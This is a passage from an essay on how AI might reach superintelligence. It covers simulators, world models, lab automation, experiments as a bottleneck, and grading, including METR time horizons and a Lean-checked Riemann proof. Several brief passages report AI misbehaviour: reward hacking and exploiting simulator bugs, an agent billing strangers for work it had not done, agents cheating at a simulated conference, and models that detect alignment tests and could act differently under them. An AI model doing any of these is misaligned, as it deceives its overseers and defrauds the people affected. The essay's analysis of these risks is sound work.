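*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) surveys how simulators misrepresent the physical world. Most simulators treat a robot's limbs as perfectly rigid, although real ones bend and vibrate. They simplify contact between surfaces, so a robot that grasps well in simulation may drop a real cup. They rarely model the battery, whose voltage falls under load and leaves the motors weaker than in training.

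An agent can also learn to exploit these errors, because training rewards whatever scores well in the simulator. Suppose one strategy in 10,000 exploits a bug that lets a robot gain speed from nothing. An agent that tries 100 strategies at random has a 1% chance of finding one, while an agent that tries a million will find about 100. More compute therefore makes this problem worse unless the simulator improves too.

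One remedy is domain randomisation, in which developers slightly change properties of the simulator, such as friction, lighting and the weight of objects, in every run. A strategy that works at only one level of friction then usually fails, so training favours strategies that work across the whole range. If the real value lies within that range, the robot can cope even if nobody has measured it. But randomisation doesn't help with effects that the developers left out of the simulator.

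Aljalbout and colleagues conclude that a perfect simulator is neither achievable nor necessary, since a robust strategy can succeed despite differences between the simulation and the real world. Fast physical skills provide good evidence for this. Simulation was key to training drones that beat human champions at racing, and four-legged robots have learned in simulation to cross rough ground.

In *Zero-HLM*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried the harder problem of getting a humanoid robot to walk around and handle objects in one long task. They filmed real scenes with a smartphone and turned the footage into simulated copies. They then steered a simulated robot through 45 demonstrations, which a program adapted to new positions of the robot and the objects. If the robot ended up slightly out of place, the program could shift the simulated objects to match and run the attempt again. This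 produced 4,800 successful demonstrations.

A control model trained only on this simulated data completed 66.7% of the full tasks on a real robot, 20 percentage points more than the same model trained on real demonstrations in matching conditions. So simulated experience can be better than real experience, at least when it covers more variations. However, generating the data was only 1.8 times as fast as collecting it in the real world, and the researchers had to film the scenes and the important objects first.

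Driving is harder to simulate because it involves other people. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars have driven nearly 200 million miles autonomously, and billions of miles in simulation. Its newest simulator generates the car's camera images and laser sensor data. It can start from a real event and change it, for example by sending a vehicle the wrong way down the road. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, Waymo adapted a general world model for this simulator to explore situations its fleet had never encountered.

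These mileage figures don't show how much simulated practice improves safety. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that simulators usually reduce people to simple agents with preset movements, and that a robot may learn to exploit this. A car that has practised among drivers who always brake in time could learn to pull out too early.

### Practising in invented worlds

Waymo's cars practise for one kind of environment, but an ASI would have to cope with unfamiliar ones, so it matters whether an agent can learn to adapt by practising in many different worlds. DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team ran an early test of this in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Each task took place in a small 3D world with its own rules, some of them hidden. For example, when a yellow sphere came near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The agent got several attempts at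 each task. Its parameters stayed fixed during a task, but it could remember earlier attempts, so it could experiment first and then use what it had found.

The team drew training tasks from a pool of 25 billion and concentrated on those at the edge of the agent's ability. On 30 new tasks designed by people, the agent improved from one attempt to the next about as quickly as human players did. Agents trained on this pool also did better than agents trained on a pool of 200 million tasks, and the difference was greater for a larger model. Training had taught the agent to experiment, but it failed at a task that people could solve, which required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations were extremely rare in its training world.

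A program generated those worlds and their rules, but it could only combine the kinds of objects and rules that DeepMind's researchers had defined. Learned world models don't need such definitions. *From Masks to Worlds* (2025) traces them from a 2018 system that trained agents in a model's "dreams" to DeepMind's Genie series, which began with simple 2D worlds learned from internet video. Genie 3, the model that Waymo adapted, turns a text description into a 3D scene that a user can move through in real time. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report in *Genie 3* that scenes stay consistent for a few minutes. The model generates each frame from the earlier ones, so errors tend to build up.

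Genie 4 followed in October 2026, with more realistic scenes and characters that can speak. According to gen-ai.news' *Google Deepmind's Genie 4 puts a modern spin on agent designs* (2026), Gemini models work in the background to keep the scene consistent. But Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* reports that continuous interaction is limited to about a minute and that the model still has trouble with several independent agents in one scene. The time limit leaves room to practise short tasks, such as picking up a cup, but not long ones, such as running a shop.

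Agents can already learn something inside such a model. In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) had an agent based on Gemini practise tasks, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, in city scenes from Genie 3. Another Gemini model scored a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, and the agent trained on the scored attempts. Its scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of a separate set of tasks in natural landscapes.

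Most of the tasks involved navigating to a target, and because a model scored them, some of the gain could come from the agent learning what earns a high score. A test in ASKA, a video game that was not part of the agent's original training, provides a more independent check. After practising in the game by itself, the agent got much further than before and built a shelter within an hour.

Pretraining alone doesn't produce these skills. Without training on games, Gemini Pro completed only 7% of the game tasks. But after that training, the finished agent scored 15% lower than the original model on competition mathematics and 20% lower on difficult science questions. The SIMA Team considers these losses modest, but the results are no evidence that practice in virtual worlds makes a model better at everything else.

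### Software and office work

Software is much easier to simulate because the training environment can be real software. A developer can give an agent a copy of a real program with a bug, run whatever the agent writes, and test the result. If the agent deletes a file by mistake, the developer starts again from a fresh copy. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) describes how hand-written generators can produce many such environments, with known interfaces and feedback. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, cites projects including Endless Terminals, which produces practice tasks for command-line work, and world models for agents that operate apps.

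Other people are again the hard part of office work to simulate. In tau-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents, a language model plays the customer, and a program checks whether the agent has left the company's database in the right state. That check is exact, but if the simulated customers are more patient than real ones, an agent can learn habits that would lose a real company business.

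### From chess to an economy

Good transfer helps only where someone can build a simulator. Chess is the easiest case because its rules are complete and take little compute to apply, and AlphaZero needed only those rules to learn the game.

Chip design is partly like chess, because digital circuits are built to follow exact logic and a program can check that a new circuit gives the same results as the old one. Heat, signal timing and manufacturing flaws are harder to model, so the manufactured chip can still perform worse than expected.

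Researchers know the physics relevant to a protein, but simulating it for long takes too much computation. A detailed simulation of the atoms advances by about a millionth of a billionth of a second per step, so a thousandth of a second takes a trillion steps. AlphaFold avoided this calculation by learning from measured protein structures, which worked because experimenters had already been measuring them for decades.

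Simulating a living cell requires knowledge that biologists don't yet have, as well as compute. In 2016 Clyde Hutchison and colleagues made a bacterium with only 473 genes, close to the fewest it could live on, and did not know what 149 of them did. More compute can't fill such gaps, because a simulator's programmers have to specify some function for each of those genes.

In an economy, people also react to forecasts. If a simulator predicts that a bank will fail next week and customers believe it, they will withdraw their money today. Economists can't rerun the 2008 crisis with different interest rates to check a simulator's predictions. Language models can play the people in a simulation, but they learned how people behave mostly from text, and what people write about money may differ from what they do with it.

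### Chaos

Weather is hard to predict for a different reason. Its physics is well understood, and computers can simulate it in considerable detail. But weather is chaotic, which means that small errors grow exponentially. An error that starts at some initial size and grows at rate k is e^(kt) times as large after time t. A forecast remains useful until the error reaches the largest size that the user can tolerate, which happens at time T:

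T = (1/k) · ln(tolerance / initial error)

Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by ln(1,000)/k, or about 7/k. If errors double every two days, k is about 0.35 per day and the improvement adds 20 days. Another 20 days would take another thousandfold improvement. In real weather the gain would probably be smaller, because very small errors grow faster than large ones. Extra compute alone doesn't help, since the limit comes from the measurements. Genewein and colleagues list complex weather systems and new organisms among the things nobody can simulate precisely for long.

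Many tasks don't need a long forecast, however. A drone in gusty wind measures its position many times a second and corrects its course, so it needs to predict only a moment ahead. A simulator can also correctly predict how often storms occur without predicting the date of any particular storm. Chaos matters most for plans that can't be corrected once they start, such as releasing a new organism into the wild.

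### The case for real, checkable environments

Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, argue that progress from AGI to ASI depends on real environments that are deterministic, meaning that the same request gets the same answer and search results appear in order of relevance, without random shuffling. An agent must also be able to check each answer against an independent record, and replies must arrive within a stated time. Most websites fail these conditions because they were designed for human users.

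An agent buying a product might have to find suppliers, compare them, ask about changes to the product, negotiate, pay and check the delivery. If the simulated environment responds correctly 90% of the time at each step, it responds correctly at all six steps only 53% of the time (0.9^6).

The calculation assumes that the agent never retries. With one retry per step, each step fails 1% of the time, and the whole chain succeeds 94% of the time. Retries do take time and money, as Ding and Wang reply, but a single retry here prevents most failures. Retrying helps only if the agent can tell that a step has failed, so checkable outcomes matter more than deterministic ones. Ding and Wang also claim that better environments bring exponential gains and better models at most linear ones. This seems wrong, because a model's errors also compound from step to step. Some unpredictability even helps in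 training, as domain randomisation shows.

Ding and Wang's objections to simulation are stronger. A simulator measures success by its own physics, so errors in that physics show up only in expensive real trials. Its developers also have to specify the reward, which invites reward hacking, while in a real market they can see whether the customer paid and the parcel arrived. Ding and Wang therefore want simulation to complement real environments, preferably commercial platforms. Both work for Alibaba, which runs such platforms, and they acknowledge that their evidence is strongest for business purchasing and that their claims about other fields are predictions. Real outcomes can also mislead, since an agent that bills strangers for work it hasn't done, as one did in Bottleneck Labs' test, would earn a reward whenever somebody paid.

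Ding and Wang's remaining objection is that a simulator can produce only situations that its physics and stock of objects allow. This is true, but those situations can still surprise the people who wrote the program. The rules of chess fit on a page, yet AlphaZero found strategies that centuries of human play had missed. Where the rules are known, as in software, circuit design and much of robotics, simulation can give an AI system far more practice than any human organisation could get.

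Practising in a simulator can't show an agent that the simulator's rules are wrong. A simulator based on Newton's laws would get the slow rotation of Mercury's orbit wrong by 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) per century, and an agent could practise in it forever without learning of the error. Astronomers found the discrepancy by observing the planet, and general relativity later explained it. A world model learned from recordings has a slight advantage, because recordings can contain patterns that nobody has described yet. But it can learn only from what somebody has recorded, so for a drug that no patient has taken, it would have to guess from the effects of similar drugs.

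## Tools, experiments and feedback from the real world

Real-world feedback is information gained by acting outside the computer. For example, to find out what a new drug does, somebody has to give it to patients and record what happens. AI systems can get this feedback through tools, which are programs and devices that a model uses while it works.

When a model uses a tool, it writes a request in a fixed format, another program carries it out, and the result becomes part of the text the model reads next. The request might be a sum for a calculator, a query for a search engine or instructions for a robotic arm. Genewein and colleagues expect an AGI to break problems down and hand the parts that need superhuman precision to tools. Anthropic describes a biomedical agent, Biomni, with access to hundreds of tools and databases.

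Most tools extend what a system can do without adding to what anyone knows about the world. A calculator returns only what follows from its inputs. A search engine can give a model information it lacks, but only if somebody has already written it down. A measuring instrument, by contrast, can return a result that nobody expected.

### Learning from consequences

The best-known case for this route is Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton wrote "The Bitter Lesson". Their argument has four premises:

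1. AI developers have used, or soon will have used, most of the human data that could still improve a strong model.
2. New theorems, technologies and scientific discoveries are not in that data.
3. Any fixed method of producing synthetic data soon falls behind a model that keeps improving.
4. An agent's own experience keeps up, because a stronger agent gets into situations that a weaker one never reaches.

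They conclude that agents will have to learn mainly from the consequences of their actions. Such agents would keep learning for months or years, instead of starting over with each conversation.

The biggest change would be in the reward. In much of today's training, a person judges an answer before anyone has tried it. An expert might score a cake recipe just by reading it, so the model can never discover a good recipe that the expert underrates. Silver and Sutton want grounded rewards, which measure what happened, such as how the cake tasted to someone who baked and ate it. A fitness adviser could learn from a user's heart rate, sleep and step count, and the user's satisfaction could adjust the weight given to each. This helps only if the user notices when the measures have gone wrong.

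Silver and Sutton's main example from the age of language models is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. This is strong evidence for the fourth premise where feedback is exact and almost instant, but much weaker evidence that the premise holds for a fitness adviser. Suppose one piece of advice lowers resting heart rate by one beat a minute more than another, and the rate varies between people with a standard deviation of about five. To detect the difference reliably, a developer would need to try each piece of advice on roughly 400 people and wait for it to take effect, whereas a proof checker can judge a proof from a single attempt.

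### Where the feedback comes from

Products already in use are the largest source of real-world feedback. A company can record whether a program ran, a customer came back or a delivery arrived, and train its next model on the attempts that went well. If a product handles a million tasks a day, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 tasks will happen about ten times a day, so developers can learn from problems that tests would have missed.

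Developers usually incorporate these lessons only when they train the next model. Continuous RL on users' tasks would shorten the delay by updating the parameters while the model is in use, as CLaaS does, but it brings the problems of forgetting and repeated safety reviews described earlier.

Robots supply feedback about the physical world, but slowly. In one day, a thousand robots that each work 20 hours gather a little over two years of experience. The 4,000 simulated robots in the earlier example would gather as much in half an hour.

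In an automated laboratory, a model designs experiments, robots carry them out, and the measurements go back to the model. The model can read them as text and use them immediately, or developers can train the model on them, which takes longer but has a lasting effect.

### GPT-5 in a robotic laboratory

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes one of the best-documented examples. OpenAI connected its GPT-5 model to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory in Boston. The goal was to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a liquid extracted from bacteria instead of in living cells. The mixture has many interacting ingredients, so the best recipe is hard to guess.

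GPT-5 designed plates of tiny reactions, with 78 recipes on each plate and four copies of each recipe. Software rejected any design that the robots couldn't carry out. The robots mixed the ingredients, usually left them for 20 hours, and measured how much of a glowing test protein each reaction had made. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next round. In six months the laboratory tested 36,000 recipes on more than 580 plates. The best recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% below the previous record of $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

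People still did a lot of the work. Ginkgo's staff wrote the robots' instructions, prepared and loaded the chemicals, and bought ingredients that GPT-5 had requested. They also improved the bacterial extract and the DNA. The largest jump came when these better materials were introduced at the same time as web access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed. However, GPT-5 had suggested several of that paper's key ingredients before it had access to it.

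The result is also narrow. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that it applies to one protein and one production system. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the new recipes on twelve other proteins, only six reached amounts visible in a standard test. Yield also depended on the container. The cheapest recipe set its record in small, hand-filled tubes and made only about a tenth as much protein per litre on the robots' plates.

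The timing is more encouraging. Run one after another, 36,000 reactions of 20 hours each would have taken 82 years. Six rounds of 20 hours take only five days, so most of the six months was spent on something other than waiting for reactions to finish. Better automation could shorten much of that remaining time. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) presents a common way for AI agents to control laboratory equipment, which cuts the time needed to connect instruments from weeks or months to hours or minutes.

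Many other experiments are harder to automate. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, the Stanford scientist James Zou tells Hall that automated laboratories mostly handle some kinds of chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. He adds that existing ones can be prohibitively expensive.

### Whether experiments set the pace

A general argument against a rapid move to ASI is that experiments are slow. New knowledge about the world requires experiments, and more compute can't speed up physical processes such as cell growth. An AI system would therefore learn about the world only as fast as it could get experimental results, however quickly it could think. Silver and Sutton suggest that this may act as a "natural brake" on AI self-improvement. Genewein and colleagues call it the "embodied bottleneck" and note that it would apply to new AI hardware,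 which somebody has to build and test.

Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI, shows how long real-world testing can take. It has entered Phase 3, the large trial that normally comes before approval. *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...* (Insilico Medicine, September 2026) calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

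Biology sets only part of the three to four years, though. If each patient needed a year of treatment, the other two or three years would go on recruiting patients, analysing results and getting approval. AI could speed up recruitment by searching health records for suitable patients, as *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests, but the year of treatment would remain.

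A survey of 637 American and British scientists suggests that testing is already falling behind new ideas. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall reports that 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. Of those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking the AI's output.

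This is good evidence that the bottleneck is moving, but weaker evidence that physical time is the cause, because a backlog can also come from a shortage of money, staff or equipment. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that only about a quarter of the scientists surveyed, and closer to a third in the physical sciences and engineering, said their constraint was physical experiments or data collection. The survey also recruited through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

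Celik (2026), in *The Socratic PAUSE*, calls the checks that scientists still have to do "verification debt", and warns that agreement between AI models doesn't count as an independent check. In laboratory science these checks can be expensive, because testing a prediction means doing the experiment.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) estimates how much AI could speed up research. According to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, scientists hardly used Claude for physical tasks. In the study's economic model, AI's current abilities could double research output in statistics and computer science, and automating every non-physical step could raise it 15- or 16-fold. The study presents these figures as scenarios, not forecasts. Fields that depend more on laboratories would presumably gain less.

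### Fewer rounds of experiments

Faster thinking can't shorten a given experiment, but it can reduce the number of experiments that have to happen one after another. A project with ten month-long rounds of experiments takes ten months, but if better planning cuts it to two rounds, it takes two months.

One way to need fewer experiments is to choose them better. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) proposes choosing them by how plausible the idea is, what the test costs and how much the result would reduce uncertainty. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 hypotheses is true. Testing them one at a time could take up to 1,023 experiments, but if each experiment rules out half of the remaining hypotheses, ten are enough. Real experiments seldom divide the possibilities so neatly, and noisy results require repeats. It is also unclear how well current models choose experiments. In the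 Ginkgo project, Smith and colleagues had another model rank GPT-5's designs, but couldn't establish that the higher-ranked designs were better.

Better choices could matter even more in medicine. If one in ten drugs that entered trials worked, and AI raised that to one in two, the same number of trials would produce five times as many useful drugs.

Running many experiments at once also saves time, as with the 36,000 reactions. This works when the design of one experiment doesn't depend on the result of another, and when there are enough materials or patients. A rare disease, for example, wouldn't have enough patients for a thousand drug trials.

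Finally, some fields need few or no new experiments. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* predicts that formal and theoretical subjects will speed up first, because computers can check the results. Other fields already have large stores of measurements, and Stanford HAI finds that most of AI's clearest scientific breakthroughs have come in these fields. But this advantage depends partly on slow experiments done in the past, as it did for AlphaFold.

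MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026) cites a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of research in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. That is possible only if little of the progress depends on long trials run one after another, because five four-year trials, each building on the last, would take 20 years.

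### AI as a normal technology

People and institutions can also be slow to use what AI makes possible. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Genewein and colleagues describe a possible future in which AI's effects are profound but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and slow enough for societies to adapt.

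Scientists' use of AI fits this picture so far. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT. These are the easiest parts of research to hand over to AI without reorganising a laboratory.

Slow adoption is a strong argument against sudden economic change but a weaker one against ASI. A lab could build a system that outperformed organisations of experts long before most companies had learned to use it. But slow adoption could also delay ASI if AI has to learn from real use. A hospital that won't let an AI system treat patients won't produce any record of how well the system's treatments work. AI would then improve slowest in the fields that are most cautious about using it, while progress in mathematics and programming would hardly be affected.

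### The abstraction barrier

Experimental results help only if a system can make sense of them, which sometimes takes a new concept. If Lerchner's abstraction barrier is real, systems trained on human ideas can't form new concepts. People developed ideas like force over many generations by observing the world and testing their guesses, while language models get these ideas ready-made. On this view, the models' superhuman results come only from speed and memory.

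Lerchner also makes the stronger claim that computation can't discover basic new concepts without a conscious being to connect symbols to the physical world. This claim draws on *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), a paper about whether AI can be conscious. *Computation enables action*, a critique of the paper, objects that there is nothing magical about biological brains. Even if *The Abstraction Fallacy* is right about consciousness, it doesn't follow that forming a concept requires it. AlphaZero learned to judge chess positions without any human games, and few people would call it conscious. More plausibly, a system needs raw data and a way to test its guesses, and developers can provide both with sensors and laboratories.

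Genewein and colleagues illustrate the barrier by imagining a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge available before Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model could work out general relativity, since it would lack calculus, the law of universal gravitation and a theory of electromagnetism. Silver and Sutton similarly suggest that a model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by the actions of spirits.

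The conclusion is hard to dispute, but the thought experiment doesn't separate a lack of concepts from a lack of evidence. Before Newton, nobody had done the experiments that led to the theory of electromagnetism. People with the same books didn't work out general relativity either. That took more than two centuries after Newton published his laws, and many new observations. Patel's proposed test, which uses texts from before 1700, has the same problem. A fairer test would use text from just before a discovery, when most of the evidence was already available.

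Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that finding patterns in data can't explain the discovery of general relativity, because Einstein had little observational data to go on. On this view, language models are good at finding patterns and increasingly good at proofs, but can't jump to a new explanation. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might* reports that Zahavy attributes this to their lack of sensory experience.

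If Zahavy is right about Einstein, some of the greatest discoveries needed a new idea rather than a new experiment. A system that could have such ideas might make these discoveries as fast as it could think, although confirming them would still take time. Astronomers had to wait for a solar eclipse in 1919 to test Einstein's prediction of how far the sun bends starlight.

AlphaZero's strategies, AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication and the recent mathematical proofs show that AI can go beyond what people already know. But people defined all of these problems in advance, so the results are weaker evidence that AI can find a new concept and see why it matters.

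In *Claude-shaped science* (2026), the physicist Matthew Schwartz describes using Claude to build a toolkit for exact calculations. Claude found uses for similar calculations in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields, a range few people could match. The connections were often correct but scientifically unremarkable until Schwartz brought in experts to steer the work towards questions that mattered in their fields. This is roughly what the abstraction barrier predicts, but it could equally reflect a lack of specialist judgement that later models will acquire.

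Even a real barrier might not prevent ASI. Genewein and colleagues suggest that it could keep each system near human level while large collectives of these systems still outperformed human organisations. Most of what companies and research groups do requires no fundamentally new concepts. The collective would be weakest in basic science, where 20,000 human experts given ten years might have an idea that no system in the collective could.

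## Grading work that people cannot check

New concepts are hard to grade as well as hard to find, and grading is also a problem for most of the other routes. RL, synthetic data and automated AI research all work by selection. A system makes many attempts, a person or a program scores them, and the developer keeps what scored well. This can take a system beyond human level only if the scores stay accurate for work that no person could have done.

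A simple formula shows how much their accuracy matters. When a judge picks the best-looking of N attempts, the chosen attempt is better than the average one by about

gain = r · m(N) · σ

σ is the standard deviation of the attempts' quality, and r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true quality. m(N) is the average height of the best of N random draws from a bell curve, in standard deviations. It is about 1.5 for ten draws, 3.2 for a thousand and 4.9 for a million. A perfect judge (r = 1) who sees ten attempts therefore gains about 1.5σ, and a poor judge with an r of 0.3 gains slightly less than that from a million. The formula also flatters the poor judge, because it assumes random errors. If one kind of bad work reliably impresses the judge, a longer search finds more of it.

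Correctness is the easiest thing to grade, because a proof either follows from its assumptions or it doesn't. It is harder to judge whether work is good, since a correct theorem can be useless and a sensible business plan can fail. General ability is harder still to measure, because ASI is defined by comparing a system with organisations of experts on virtually all tasks, and nobody can run that comparison.

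### A proof that nobody has read

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, after months of work with Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge published only Lean code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading the code's 17 million lines at one line every five seconds, eight hours a day, would take almost twelve working years.

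It took a day to confirm that the proof was correct. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things that had to hold:

- the formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis
- the code compiles
- the theorem it proves is exactly that statement
- every step of the proof is valid

Only the first of these needs a mathematician's judgement, and experts had already vetted the statement, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Programs could check the rest, and dozens of people compiled the code, while several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. The checks ran on a bare export of the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered. That precaution will matter more as the systems that write proofs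 become more capable.

Five days later Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a 76,000-line version, about 220 times shorter. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that both versions passed their checks.

Ordinary proofs are much harder to check. On the day Alpöge released the code, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without Lean. Readers using AI models reported problems within hours, but people have to decide whether each one is real.

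The Lean checks don't show why the proof works. Rubinstein's guide to the ideas is 265 pages long and relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years.

Machines can therefore check work far beyond what people can read, if people can write down exactly what they want. The Riemann hypothesis is short to state. A full specification of a secure operating system would be long and might contain mistakes, and nobody can write a formal definition of a good school. In mathematics, at least, the range of what people can state formally keeps growing. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) points out that researchers can reuse every object and result added to Lean's library.

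### Finding the right question

Ord argues in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* that a machine could automate proof completely and still leave the deepest part of mathematics to people. There are too many possible statements to try them all. If statements were written in an alphabet of 50 symbols, a machine that settled one every microsecond would need about 50 trillion years to get through those 16 symbols long. Even a perfect judge of interesting questions would not help much if it had to look at every candidate. Mathematicians somehow find good questions without generating most of the bad ones.

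Ord thinks there is so little evidence that AI can do this partly because nobody has a good benchmark for asking questions. Without one, there is also no reliable reward for training the skill.

Ord adds that a yes/no question already contains all the information in the eventual theorem except one bit, the answer. This is true, but the amount of missing information is a poor measure of the effort needed to find it. Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859, and it took 167 years to settle whether it was true.

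Ord's point about new fields is stronger. A proof checker gives no reward for ideas like the ones behind the geometry of curved surfaces. That geometry needed no advanced mathematics, and someone could have explained the key ideas to Euclid in an afternoon, but nobody thought of them for another two thousand years.

The Riemann proof came three months after Ord's essay and doesn't refute this argument, since it answered an old question, but it shows how far a system can get on such questions. Patel makes the same point about the Navier–Stokes equations, where AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask powerful questions. People have posed many problems that are still open, and in October OpenAI released 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. An ASI could not rely on these problems indefinitely, though, because it has to outdo whole research fields, and choosing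 problems is a large part of research.

### From checkable tasks to the rest

In the RL experiments described earlier, training on mathematics barely improved performance in some other subjects and had unpredictable effects in others. If skills learned on checkable tasks did carry over to other fields, developers would not need a good grader in every field.

Todd (2026) is more optimistic in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, arguing that critics confuse being worse at something with not improving at it. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on hard-to-check tasks, partly because skills carry over from easier-to-check ones. Todd adds that checkability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on these tasks but take longer. Todd concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

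METR's recent tests partly support this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. But METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing such tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in mathematics and programming, and warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

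Models seem to be getting better at work that is hard to check, from a lower starting point. It is less clear that the improvement comes from training on checkable tasks, because labs have changed many other things at the same time.

These results are also a poor measure of progress above human level. A test with an answer key written by experts can show that a system is catching up with them. Once the system is better than the experts, its best answers will sometimes differ from the key and be counted as wrong.

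### Cheating the grader

It is hard to write a test that no system can cheat on. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR removed 15 tasks from a set of 170 for AI models and changed 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to reward-hack.

METR's staff could find these faults because they understood the tasks. In work beyond human level, a cheat could pass for a brilliant solution.

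Other agents may help catch those that cheat. In 2026, Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind simulated a mathematics conference in which some agents cheated and others acted as whistleblowers. In mathematics, someone can check the step that a whistleblower objects to, but an accusation about a business strategy may be as hard to judge as the strategy itself.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of AI progress avoids asking how good a piece of work is. METR gives AI models tasks, mostly in software, and compares their success with the time that skilled people need. For each model it fits a curve of this form:

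chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a 27-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 27 hours, though it may finish them much sooner.

The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They find that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

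The growth rate of the time horizons is more certain than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62. The growth rate might also be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because the times for those tasks would then be too short. The reanalysis could not test for this.

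A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people can be a small or a large step in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks lasting 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

Long tasks are the main difficulty. The January version of the set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. When a model can do nearly everything in the set, its score depends on the few tasks it still fails. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the example of Opus 4.6, whose horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

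METR has since added longer tasks, but timing people on them gets expensive. At the present rate, the horizon would reach a working year, about 2,000 hours, in less than two years. To time three people on each of 30 tasks of that length, METR would have to pay for 90 years of skilled work. The horizon would grow another tenfold during the year this took.

It is also uncertain how well the tasks represent real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that automatic scoring favours clear-cut tasks. It compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's tasks. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

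This is a strong reason not to read 27 hours as the length of job one can hand to an AI. But the 80% threshold may exaggerate the gap. If one in five of the tasks that staff assign is impossible or too vague to complete, no system can reliably pass 80%.

Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) studied 55 tests and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of ability from tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as intended). Such a model could behave differently when it knows that someone is testing its alignment.

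### Grading beyond human level

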